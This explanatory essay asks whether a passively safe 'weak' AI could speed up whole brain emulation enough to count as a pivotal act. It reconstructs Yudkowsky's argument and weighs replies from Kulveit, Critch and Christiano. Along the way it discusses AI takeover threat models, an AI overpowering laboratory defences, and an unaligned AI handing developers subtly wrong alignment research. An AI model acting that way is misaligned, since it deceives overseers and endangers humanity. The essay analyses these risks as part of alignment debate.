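# Is any AI strong enough to speed up brain emulation already too strong to be safe?

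## What are a pivotal act, a weak AI and a brain emulation?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to copy a particular brain into software, in enough detail that the copy thinks and behaves as the original would. Nobody has done this for any mammal. It comes up in debates about the dangers of advanced AI because emulated people, running on fast computers, might finish work that ordinary people could not finish in time, including making AI safe. Emulation looks far off, and dangerous AI may arrive sooner, so one proposal is to use a safer kind of AI to speed up the development of emulation.

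Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who expects sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone unless something changes. He thinks no AI is both weak enough to be safe without further precautions and strong enough to stop other people from building a catastrophic one. If he is right, this proposal fails. Much depends on what counts as stopping other people and on what "weak" means.

### Pivotal acts

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, use the term *pivotal act* for an action big enough to get humanity out of danger. *Pivotal act*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital, defines such acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Such an act decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, above all by preventing anyone from building a catastrophic AI.

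Arbital's definition of a pivotal act is deliberately strict because people whose research turns out to matter less than they hoped will want to argue that it is still relevant by some longer route. One example that falls short is a heavily confined AI that can only confirm that certain theorems, chosen beforehand, have proofs. It would advance mathematics, which helps alignment research, but mathematics has many other inputs. People would still be racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities in all areas), and they would be in about as much danger as before.

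Curing cancer fails for the same reason. It would save millions of lives, but Arbital lists it as a non-example, with the comment "good for you, but it didn't resolve the alignment problem". Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts does include a limited AI that can upload humans (the informal word for emulating them) and run them at speeds closer to an AI's own. The uploaded people would not have solved anything yet, but they would be the only uploads in the world and would have far more time to think than anyone else.

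An improvement has to be large to count as pivotal, but there is no sharp threshold. Arbital compares technological progress to a deck of cards in which the red aces are good superintelligences, the black aces are disastrous ones, and dealing stops at the first ace. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal, and a card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be pivotal either. Help with emulation that comes in degrees, such as a few years saved, is hard to classify because it can easily fall between these cases.

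Until November 2021, Arbital used "pivotal" for catastrophes as well as beneficial events, so older texts may call it a pivotal event when an AI takes over the universe and kills everyone. Researchers kept wanting a word for the beneficial events alone, and the bad ones are now called "existential catastrophes". The change put two items about brains on separate lists. Uploading people is a potential pivotal act. A complete scan of a human brain, detailed enough to show the tiny packets of signalling chemical where neurons meet, is now listed as a catastrophe, in a scenario where the scan reveals the brain's algorithms and a misaligned AI based on them soon follows.

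### Weak AI and passive safety

Yudkowsky compares an AGI working on a pivotal act to the core of a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only while its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down. A *passively safe* AI needs no such upkeep, because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe even if its goals are wrong. Yudkowsky's example of a passively safe object is a sponge. Arbital lists Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as "AIs" that are absolutely safe but useless for any pivotal act.

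In this debate, a *weak AI* is an AI whose abilities are limited enough to make it passively safe. Philosophers use the phrase differently, to mean an AI without a mind.

Weakness is easy to confuse with alignment. An AI is weak if it could do little harm even with the worst possible goals. A chess program has no regard for human life, but this doesn't matter because all it can do is play chess. An AGI with excellent goals may be perfectly safe, but it isn't weak, because its safety depends on those goals being right and staying right.

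The theorem machine relies on confinement. It might contain a formidable intelligence, and people would then be safe from it only as long as somebody made sure the box held. Because the machine needs this precaution, its safety is not passive in Yudkowsky's sense, however little it outputs.

A "passively safe" AI can still do harm. An example on Arbital is a mass malfunction in which robotic cars deliberately run over pedestrians. Many people would die, but humanity would recover. Cars that could do this and nothing worse would still be weak AI, because passive safety only rules out catastrophes from which humanity would not recover.

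### Brain emulation

The standard account of emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). It describes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail, then building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. The word "emulation" comes from computing. A simulation only has to reproduce a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of that behaviour, at some chosen level of detail.

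Sandberg and Bostrom also put the difference formally. Describe the brain by a state x(t), which changes by a rule f under inputs I and produces outputs O through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X(t) and rule F, simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

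This standard is too strict. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, so a tiny initial error would grow until the copy and the original did different things. But brains are also noisy, and they work despite the noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

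*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary model is a simulation, and it fails outside the material it learned from, which is where emulated researchers would have to do nearly all their work.

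Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grades brain emulation on a scale of success. A fairly early level is a model that shows the basic activity of a human brain, such as deep sleep. Using emulated people as researchers requires a much higher level, an emulation that can perform all the tasks of some normal human job. Whether such an emulation would be conscious is a separate item on the scale, which the roadmap mostly does not address.

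An emulation would itself be a form of AI, according to *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. People who build *de novo* AGI have to find a way to produce intelligence through engineering and training, whereas people who build an emulation have to copy an intelligence that already exists. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that this copying requires a full description of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, but very little understanding of how the parts together produce thought.

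In outline the work has six stages.

1. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, so that its fine structure survives.
2. They cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each one sharply enough to show single synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another).
3. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes.
4. Neuroscientists infer how each part behaves, for instance how strongly a given synapse acts on the neuron beyond it.
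5. A computer simulates the whole, along with some sort of body and surroundings.
6. Researchers test the result against what they know of the original's brain activity and behaviour.

The stages do not strictly follow the numbered order. Zanichelli and colleagues add a step before all of them, recording activity in living brains, because the fourth and sixth stages depend on it. Sandberg and Bostrom want testing at every step, so that bad data from one stage do not cause errors in the next.

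The third stage yields a *connectome*, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) lists 302 neurons and roughly 6,700 synapses for the worm *C. elegans*, and about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses for the fruit fly. A connectome falls far short of an emulation. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since the 1980s, but in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng points out that nobody has emulated the worm's brain activity from it. He concludes that the diagram alone does not hold enough information.

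Zanichelli and colleagues give the usual figure of 86 billion neurons for the human brain, and between 100 and 1,000 trillion synapses. That is some 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly has, and at least two million times as many synapses. Both human figures are uncertain. The 86 billion comes from four male brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that so small a sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same counting method, suggests between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap, but it hardly matters here, since a project that could copy 60 billion neurons could presumably copy 100 billion. The tenfold range in the synapse count matters more to anyone budgeting for an emulation.

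### Specialised systems and general agents

AI is already used in this work, and it comes in two kinds with different implications for safety. A *specialised system* is an AI trained for one kind of task. An example is the software in the third stage, which marks where one neuron ends and the next begins in microscope images. It might become far better at this than any human and still be unable to do anything else.

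A *general agent* plans and carries out long, varied tasks with tools. For example, it could run a mapping project by deciding what to image next, writing its own analysis code and tracking down errors. Research is moving in that direction. The McGovern Institute describes an MIT doctoral student, Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI agents to help construct a complete wiring diagram of the brain. The Arbital entry describes a hypothetical extreme case, in which operators tell an AI in a single sentence to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed, and the AI works out how and does it.

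Whether an AI is specialised or general is only a rough guide to whether it is weak or strong. A clumsy general agent may be unable to cause a catastrophe, and a system specialised in designing viruses might not be weak at all. Each system has to be assessed for what it could do if its goals were bad, which is usually easier for a program that only labels images.

The hypothetical AI in the Arbital entry does the whole job by itself and can build molecular nanotechnology, so it is not weak. The proposal to speed up emulation would require less of an AI, because people would still run the project and the AI would only shorten the wait. 80,000 Hours thinks emulation is likely this century unless other forms of AI come first and change the course of events. If de novo AGI is closer than emulation, saving a year or two on emulation will not change which arrives first. The AI would have to save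 much more time than that while remaining too weak to be dangerous itself. Could a passively safe AI bring emulation forward by decades, and would that be a pivotal act?

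## How does the argument against weak pivotal acts run?

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. In points 5 to 9 and point 11, he argues that there are no weak pivotal acts. He calls the list poorly organised, and he never arranged these points as premises and a conclusion, so any version in that form is partly a reconstruction.

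A weak pivotal act would have to meet three conditions together:

- The AI is passively safe.
- The act stops every other catastrophic AGI.
- People cannot already do it without AI.

Many things meet one or two of these conditions. Yudkowsky's sponge is passively safe but can't stop an AI lab from destroying the world. A machine that could destroy every advanced computer chip on Earth could stop every lab, but it would hardly be passively safe. Yudkowsky's example of a proposal that is too weak is to have GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He expects this to be "cool" but not to stop the next AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

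The argument includes the condition about what people can already do because an act that needs no AI gives nobody a reason to build one. If diplomats could end the danger with a treaty tomorrow, they should do so. In a long online conversation in September 2021, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned Yudkowsky about why he finds alignment so hard. Yudkowsky said that if the decisive act didn't require superintelligence, people could do it right away, and that as far as he could tell no such act exists.

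The no-weak-pivotal-act argument then goes like this:

1. Once one developer can build a catastrophic AGI, others will soon be able to as well, and one of them will do it unless something stops them.
2. So humanity needs a pivotal act, which stops all of them.
3. People cannot carry out such an act with their own abilities.
4. So an AI that makes one possible must be able to do things that people could not work out how to do.
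5. An AI with that much ability could also cause a catastrophe if its goals were wrong.
6. Therefore no passively safe AI can make possible a pivotal act that people could not already carry out.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Most of the dispute is about whether an AI capable of a pivotal act is always capable of causing a catastrophe. In point 9, Yudkowsky accepts that any AGI performing a pivotal act would therefore be dangerous, which is why he compares it to a reactor core.

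### Two thresholds

The argument compares two levels of ability. Write u(a) for the least ability an AI needs in order to make the act a possible, and d for the least ability at which an unaligned AI becomes dangerous to humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky's claim is that

u(a) ≥ d, for every pivotal act a that people cannot carry out without AI.

One act with u(a) < d would refute the argument, because an AI with an ability between those two values would be strong enough to help and too weak to be a threat. If u(a) is above d for every act, any AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to help.

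Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, argues in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) that much of the list depends on treating AI systems as either weak or strong, with a sudden jump in ability between the two. On this view, weak systems won't kill anyone but won't help with alignment either, while strong systems would help but will kill everyone by default. If ability grows continuously, there must be systems in between, such as one that is slightly superhuman in some useful field but still bad at devising plans to kill everyone. Kulveit thinks the assumed discontinuity is a large part of why points 5, 6, 7 and 11 are so bleak.

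In-between systems do not by themselves refute the inequality, though, because ability could rise smoothly and still pass d before it reached u(a) for any pivotal act. Kulveit says plainly that continuity does not imply safety. But continuity does give researchers more than one try, since they could see a model become slightly deceptive, and slow down, before it became good at deception.

A single number is a crude measure of ability for something as lopsided as a chess program. A profile, with a separate score for each kind of task, is more accurate. Only some profiles are dangerous, and Yudkowsky's claim becomes that every profile good enough for a pivotal act is dangerous. This version is harder to defend because an AI can score very high on one kind of task and low on all the others. To rule out those lopsided profiles, Yudkowsky needs a reason why high scores on useful tasks lead to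 high scores on dangerous ones.

He also needs a rough idea of how large u(a) is, and uses "burn all GPUs" as an example. GPUs are the chips on which developers train most large AI systems. Self-replicating nanomachines, released into the open air, would melt every GPU in the world and harm nothing else. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend this. He told Ngo that it would be needlessly hard to align, since the machines would have to cope with the complications of the outside world, and that he had a more alignable act in mind. He didn't name that act, which was also outside the Overton window, the range of proposals people consider politically acceptable.

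Yudkowsky uses burning the GPUs as a measure of power, and he calls it a mild overestimate of what a pivotal act would take. He tests other people's proposals for aligning AI by asking whether they would work on a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world, and he finds that many clever-sounding methods fail this test.

To support the inequality and show that no weak pivotal act exists, Yudkowsky needs a lower bound on u(a), a level of ability below which no pivotal act is possible. His measure is an overestimate, so it gives an upper bound. It shows that some pivotal act needs no more than the ability to build GPU-eating nanomachines, but leaves open whether another needs much less. The argument therefore depends on the overestimate being "mild", which Yudkowsky supports by appeal to the other points on his list.

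### What supports the premises

Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. GPUs are everywhere, and the resources needed to build a catastrophic AGI keep falling as researchers improve algorithms and publish them. He thinks that if every large developer refrained from building one, this would only delay it, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. In his conversation with Ngo, he estimated that the period when only a few actors have AGI would last three months to two years at best.

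This is a forecast based on evidence about chips, publishing and politics. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records how eight members of the AI laboratory's alignment team responded to the whole list of arguments, and they were divided on this one. Some thought that cooperation between Western laboratories was feasible and might buy enough time. One agreed that a weak system is not enough, but only assuming that the world can't cooperate to avoid AGI. If cooperation is possible, u(a) may fall a long way, because the act no longer has to overcome anybody's resistance.

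Catching up matters so much because Yudkowsky thinks nobody can repair the damage afterwards. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the reasoning: people can't defeat a superintelligence that is trying to defeat them, so they have to prevent anyone from building it. A reader replied that some attacks do look easy for an intelligent attacker, need few resources to start and are hard to defend against. If defence were usually easier than attack, a world with several AGIs might survive one bad one, and the pivotal act would not need to stop every rival in advance.

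**The AI must do what people could not.** Part of this claim is deductive. If people can't perform an act by themselves but can with a certain AI, then the AI supplies something they lacked.

Yudkowsky goes further and says that the AI must supply an idea, something its makers "could not figure out how to do", but that does not follow. People also fail to do things they understand, because the work would take too long or cost too much. A team that knows how to trace a neuron through a stack of microscope images may still be unable to trace billions of them. A program that traced them would provide labour, without needing to supply any idea the team could not have come up with.

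Yudkowsky expects ideas to be the missing part because the people who want to stop catastrophic AGI are up against others at about their own level who don't want to be stopped. More labour that both sides can buy is unlikely to settle such a contest. This reasoning is plausible for a contest, but much less so for science that nobody is trying to obstruct.

**Abilities generalise.** Yudkowsky's example is that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but lacks the ability to drive blue ones, because any method that training finds for driving red cars also works for blue cars. One could perhaps train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but that would align it without making it weaker.

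The evidence for generalisation is empirical, and some of it is good. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* cites the human brain, which can do astrophysics although evolution never selected anyone for it. In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky recalls a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI developers to need separate training for many fields. Yudkowsky had argued that people design cars without a special part of the brain for it. GPT-3, an early large language model, then generalised more widely than even he had predicted. The DeepMind researchers agreed with this point more than with almost any other on the list.

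They agreed that abilities spread beyond the task a developer had in mind, but that leaves open how far they spread. The example of red and blue cars strongly favours Yudkowsky, because a car's colour makes no difference to driving it. Driving and chess have much less in common, and skill at one has never produced skill at the other. For any proposed use of AI, someone has to find out whether skill at the useful task would also bring skill at the dangerous ones.

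Ngo objected that human brains have been selected very little for science and a great deal for things like taking over the tribe, so an AI might reach Einstein's level at science well before it became that good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but answered that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will always overestimate how far they can push an AI's scientific ability without also getting the other.

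Yudkowsky also conceded that there would be a plausible way to save the world if aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famously hard problem in number theory. Developers could try to build a "shallow" mind that learned an enormous number of proof patterns by practising against itself, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his model of intelligence ruled it out.

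Yudkowsky doesn't think every superhuman ability is dangerous. He accepts that a lopsided profile is possible in mathematics, at least for a single theorem only mildly out of human reach. But he denies that the real world has any task that, like the aliens' theorem, is both narrow enough for a shallow system and important enough to save everybody. When Ngo suggested using AI to make faster progress on alignment, Yudkowsky answered that this has no significant overlap with proving the theorem. The AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considers both more dangerous than designing nanomachines.

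**Large tasks can't be learned through repeated failure.** Machine learning usually works by trial and error on a huge scale. AlphaZero learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed human knowledge of the game in about a day, and losing a game did no harm. Yudkowsky argues in his point 11 that pivotal tasks don't allow this kind of practice. A million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive, and people would notice the first failed attempt to burn all the GPUs.

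An AI that does well only at tasks it has practised can't perform a pivotal act, because it has no way to practise one. An AI that can go from safe, easy practice to a huge real-world task it has never attempted has the kind of far-reaching ability that makes an unaligned system dangerous. This argument holds for any task that can't be rehearsed, but which tasks those are is an empirical question. Burning all the GPUs clearly can't be rehearsed, but much of ordinary science can, since a wrong guess about the shape of a cell in an image harms nobody and the AI can try again on another image. One of the DeepMind researchers agreed that many important tasks lack a safe place to practise, but did not accept that the solution must be a pivotal act.

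Yudkowsky says that people have looked for weak pivotal acts and found none. There is no proof that such an act is impossible, but he sees no reason why one should exist.

This support rests entirely on the failure to find a counterexample, so its strength depends on how well people have searched. People have suggested some candidates. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, a page of collected posts on the subject, lists one about bacteria that decompose metal and another about AIs that do mathematics. *Is this a weak pivotal act* proposes nanobots that eat only evil AGIs. Its author had often read that there are no weak pivotal acts but couldn't find an explanation. The nanobots fail the safety condition. They would be at least as hard to design as GPU-eaters, because they would also have to tell an evil AGI from any other program.

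But the search has been small, informal and mostly public. Anyone who thought of a workable act might well keep quiet about it, as Yudkowsky did about the one he preferred to burning GPUs. People have also looked mainly for dramatic acts that an AI could carry out quickly, and hardly at all for slow technical projects that AI might speed up, so a decade without a workable proposal of the first kind is little evidence against the second.

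### Objections

One objection is that Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists is a universal negative, and failing to think of exceptions doesn't prove it. The usual reply is to ask the critic for an example, so that people can argue about whether it would be safe and whether it would be enough. That is a fair way to run the debate, but it isn't evidence for the claim, and someone who can't name an act today can reasonably remain unsure.

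A better reply gives a direct reason to expect u(a) ≥ d, without relying on a survey of examples. Rival laboratories have money, security staff and clever people, and a pivotal act has to defeat whatever they do to protect their projects. An AI that can get past the defences of every laboratory in the world can presumably get past those of the laboratory that built it, which makes it dangerous if its goals are wrong.

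The reply works for acts that overpower somebody, but not for acts that lead people to stop voluntarily or give them a safe alternative they prefer. The DeepMind researchers' comments on point 7 divide in much the same way. Three agreed, with qualifications, that there are no weak pivotal acts. One agreed if the act must be a discrete move that drastically changes the situation, another if it must prevent any other AGI from being created, and the third with caveats about cooperation. A fourth disagreed because the problem may have engineering solutions that don't involve a powerful general agent.

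Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepts much of point 7 but rejects the conclusion Yudkowsky draws from it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he agrees that a single actor can't safely bring about so large a change, and concludes that none should try. He argues that humanity can still aim for a pivotal outcome through a pivotal process, in which many states, companies and other institutions each do a part.

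Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is far more secure and a network of devices can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if one group designed the devices, others built them and each government decided whether to install them in its own territory. Critch admits that the coordination would be very difficult and doesn't predict that it would succeed, but he thinks the process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece. His earlier post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argued that merely intending to shut down everyone else's projects harms the laboratory that intends it, because rivals who learn of the plan become frightened and rush their own work.

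Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less alarming than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had deliberately chosen a frightening example so that nobody could overlook how frightening such plans are.

Yudkowsky is more convincing on the details of the immune system, but Critch has a point about the structure of the argument. The definition of a pivotal act doesn't require it to be done by one actor or in one day, and a decisive change that took fifteen years and forty governments would improve humanity's prospects just as much. Spreading the work among institutions doesn't by itself reduce the total ability required, but it may greatly reduce the ability required of any one participant, including any one AI. If governments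 could do all the work without AI, the change wouldn't count as a weak pivotal act in the strict sense, because people could already do it. That would instead mean Yudkowsky is wrong to say people can't stop catastrophic AGI by themselves.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who has debated Yudkowsky on these questions for years, goes further than Critch and doubts that any pivotal act or process is needed. In his response to the list, he argued that aligned AI systems can lower the risk through many ordinary-sized contributions. They can advance alignment research and demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous. They can also use up what he calls "free energy", the unclaimed opportunities, such as insecure computers, that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. On this view, the risk falls gradually, and the search for one decisive act misleads people about what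 they should be doing.

The DeepMind researchers were mostly sympathetic. The claim that a pivotal act is necessary was among those they disagreed with most strongly, although they accepted that the period of acute danger has to end somehow. Christiano's view is also most open to objection on this point. Ten measures that each cut the risk a little may leave most of it in place, and people can keep listing helpful measures without checking whether they add up to enough. Some of the free energy may also be impossible to use up ethically. If an unaligned AI could grow by manipulating voters on a huge scale, no responsible developer could remove that opportunity by manipulating them first.

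Christiano's systems are also meant to be aligned, which a weak AI need not be. An AI with bad goals that does alignment research could give its developers a subtly wrong answer, and Yudkowsky denies that people could check an output powerful enough to save the world. So Christiano's objection casts doubt on the need for one enormous act, but it doesn't identify a weak AI that could do the job.

### One system or several

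The inequality assumes that one system must supply all the ability people lack, because u(a) is the ability that a single AI needs. Yudkowsky likewise writes of resorting to "some cognitive system" that can do what its makers could not. The assumption is fairly natural for burning all the GPUs, because the planning, the chemistry and the search for the chips have to fit together in a hostile world, and whatever fits them together needs to understand them all.

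Other projects may come apart more easily. Suppose that an act a divides into tasks a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, that a separate AI handles each one, and that people put the results together. Then it is possible that

u(aᵢ) < d for every task aᵢ, even though u(a) ≥ d.

No single system would be dangerous or able to perform the act by itself. Yudkowsky's inequality would still hold for any AI that performed the whole act alone, but people wouldn't need to build one.

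Weak systems may be enough if people can put the pieces together themselves. Otherwise, people will want an AI to do it, and that AI may need an ability of d or more. *How could we know that an AGI system will have good consequences?* raises a related doubt about building nanotechnology from a chain of small, human-like steps of reasoning: if somebody finds a way to chain such steps into a design for nanomachines, the same kind of chaining might also produce a system that builds them for a bad purpose.

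Brain emulation is a good case to test this on. The work already falls into stages, some of which people understand well, and most of the stages, such as slicing a brain, don't require outwitting an opponent.

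## Would earlier emulation be a pivotal act?

Earlier emulation would prevent a catastrophic AGI only if the emulated people then did something to stop it. Suppose AI saves thirty years of work, and the first emulated person starts running in 2045 instead of 2075. Every AI laboratory would still be open, and one of them could build a catastrophic AGI the following week.

The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* separates the question of when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence from the question of whether it would matter if it did. Emulation would be no use if it arrived too late, and it might be no use even if it arrived in time.

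The uploading item on Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts also specifies running the uploads fast. In its example, an AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster than life, giving each a year of thought in just under an hour. According to Arbital, this "would not of itself save the world or destroy it", because the researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail. It counts as pivotal because researchers who had been racing everyone else at the same speed would now have almost unlimited time to check their work. In Arbital's deck-of-cards analogy, this act changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red.

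Arbital compares a world that has the fifty uploads with a world that has none. That comparison doesn't fully apply to a project that only speeds up emulation, because without the project the same uploads would still arrive, but later. The years saved are decisive only if the danger comes during those years.

### Ten thousand researcher-years in a year

The usual proposal is that emulated researchers would solve alignment by having far longer to work on it. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, gave a talk in 2023 on a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed the plan with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the organiser of the dialogue in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023). The organiser described uploading as a third way, besides slowing AI down and making alignment researchers more productive, that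 would "simply" run the researchers faster.

If N emulations run at s times human speed for t calendar years, the amount of research they do is

W = N × s × t.

In one calendar year, 100 emulations running at 100 times human speed would do 10,000 researcher-years of work. An institute of 10,000 ordinary people would do the same amount, but they would have only a year to build on each other's results. Each emulation would experience a century, long enough to try an approach, find that it fails and start again many times. If solving alignment takes a series of ideas that each depend on the last, that extra time would be more useful than extra people.

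Enough hardware has to exist, because running 100 people at 100 times normal speed takes at least as much computing as running 10,000 people at normal speed. The researchers also have to divide the work sensibly and keep each other's results. This gets harder if many of them are copies of one person, since copies would tend to have the same blind spots.

The calculation also treats thinking as the only thing that takes time. Suppose that 10% of a century-long research programme consists of waiting for things that emulation doesn't speed up, such as experiments on large AI systems. Then the programme takes

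100 × (0.10 + 0.90/100) = 10.9 years,

which is roughly nine times faster than ordinary research, though the researchers think 100 times faster. A training run that lasts a month would feel to them like more than eight years. So the figure of 10,000 researcher-years is about right for pure theory and far too generous for a field that learns mainly by experiment. Nobody knows which of these alignment will turn out to be.

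### The case made by Salamon and Shulman

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, who both worked on the risks of advanced AI, made the fullest early case for emulation as a step towards safe AGI. Salamon presented it in a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, using the example of an arms race in which the leader is some years ahead, as the United States was when it built a nuclear bomb about four years before any other country. If the leader gets emulations first and can run them 1,000 times faster than biological brains, a four-year lead gives the emulations 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

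Salamon adds that fast emulations would experience computers as slow. She cites Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months, and argues that this would stop for uploads because they would speed up whenever computers did. They could also monitor their experimental AI programs more closely. In a conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, she also argues that such researchers would have a lot of thinking time for each unit of computing power, and so would tend to understand an AI design in depth instead of relying on brute force. This partly answers the worry about slow experiments, because a team for whom every experiment takes subjective years has a strong reason to do theory, though theory may not be enough.

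In an informal poll described in the abstract, the vast majority of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. These participants were enthusiasts, and they were polled well before modern language models existed.

Salamon and Shulman thought the danger would remain after emulation, which they call an unstable state that the world would soon leave. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated humans can design it faster. People could also try variations on an emulated brain or its education, then copy any version that worked across all the available hardware. A single clan of copies might take over by economic means or by hacking. Salamon lists the stable states that could follow: totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one, or extinction. Emulation is worth having only if it makes a controlled explosion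 more likely. She thinks it probably does, but she is less certain that people could make emulation come first, partly because better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes that worry its main argument.

### Could the same computers run something stronger?

A computer that can run an emulation can also run other programs. Evolution fitted the brain's way of computing to living cells, so a neuron-by-neuron copy is unlikely to be the best use of a large computer. One commenter on the davidad dialogue suggests that the brain may use dozens of neurons and hundreds of synapses to do a single useful mathematical operation, just because one neuron can't do it. An AI designed for chips could do the operation directly. So by the time somebody has the hardware to run emulated researchers,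 somebody else can probably run a stronger AI on the same hardware.

A commenter estimated how many emulations the world's computers could run, using figures from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap and assuming that those computers together manage about 10²² operations a second. They could run fewer than 10,000 emulations at normal speed if it is enough to model neurons as simple units that fire or don't fire, and at most one if an emulation also needs the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell. The team of 100 at 100 times human speed would therefore need about all the computing power on Earth in the first case and some 10,000 times as much in the second. The world has more computers now than when the commenter wrote, but not 10,000 times more.

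Another commenter estimated that one upload would need 300,000 times the processing power of GPT-4, by multiplying together allowances for the number of synapses, their complexity, continuous learning, data transfer and a simulated body. When a reader questioned the synapse count, the commenter conceded that it was ten times too high. That correction lowers the estimate to 30,000 times GPT-4, but the upload would still cost more than putting ten or a hundred people in an office, which was the commenter's comparison.

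The best reply is that a computer powerful enough to run a stronger AI can't do so until somebody writes the software. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) set out an argument made by several AI researchers and commentators that computing power beyond that of a human brain will become cheap within decades, and that software for human-level AI will probably follow within another two decades. If so, people could have enough computing power to run a brain emulation up to twenty years before they know how to write human-level AI. Emulation could arrive in that period if the scanning and neuroscience were already finished.

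The reply shows that the order isn't fixed, but the gap looks much less likely than it did in 2010. Language models already do a good deal of intellectual work on a tiny fraction of the hardware anyone expects an emulation to need. The objection also implies a limit on how much AI can help, because faster scanning and tracing can't make emulation arrive before computers can run it at a useful speed.

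### Who has the emulations first?

Salamon's 4,000 years apply only to a leader whose rivals have no emulations. If rival laboratories run their own at 100 times human speed and set them to building AGI, they gain the same extra century as the safety researchers. A danger that was ten years away then arrives in about five weeks, at least if thinking is the only thing that limits their progress.

The advantage of earlier emulation depends on having a lead and using it for safety work. A six-month lead would give emulations running at 100 times human speed fifty subjective years. That might be plenty, but a company that had just spent a fortune on emulation would be under pressure to use those years to make money, and the most profitable thing a team of emulated brilliant engineers could build might well be an AGI.

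Emulations might make it easier for rivals to cooperate. Salamon points out that people already know roughly how humans behave, so they could design rules and institutions for emulations before the technology arrives. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for their group. He argues that such groups could help solve global coordination problems, but could also increase the risk that somebody overrides human values. Having members who never disagree or defect helps an organisation break agreements as much as it helps it keep them.

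### An emulation that can't learn

Davidad has said many times that uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Learning seems to depend largely on synaptic plasticity, which is how synapses change in strength with experience. A static scan shows the synapses at one moment, so someone would still have to work out the rules by which they change. The dialogue compares the likely result to H.M., a patient who could not form new memories.

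The difficulty comes partly from the argument that makes the plan look feasible. Davidad argues that people react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse any further than across a synapse, so thinking must happen electrically, in the synapses and cell membranes, and a scan can ignore most of the rest. Commenters objected that this covers three-second reactions, while most of what matters in research takes much longer than five minutes. One pointed out that the worm *C. elegans* learns a new preferred temperature through a change inside a neuron. The change requires the cell to make proteins and takes several hours, so a model of fast electrical signals would miss it.

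To gauge how much an emulation could do without learning, the organiser imagined uploading an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist at the door of the exam room, and guessed that the upload would do about as well as the student. Another participant replied that the student had done most of the figuring out during the months of practice beforehand. On this view, an emulation of the physicist Ed Witten that couldn't grow intellectually would know a great deal of string theory but never write a groundbreaking paper.

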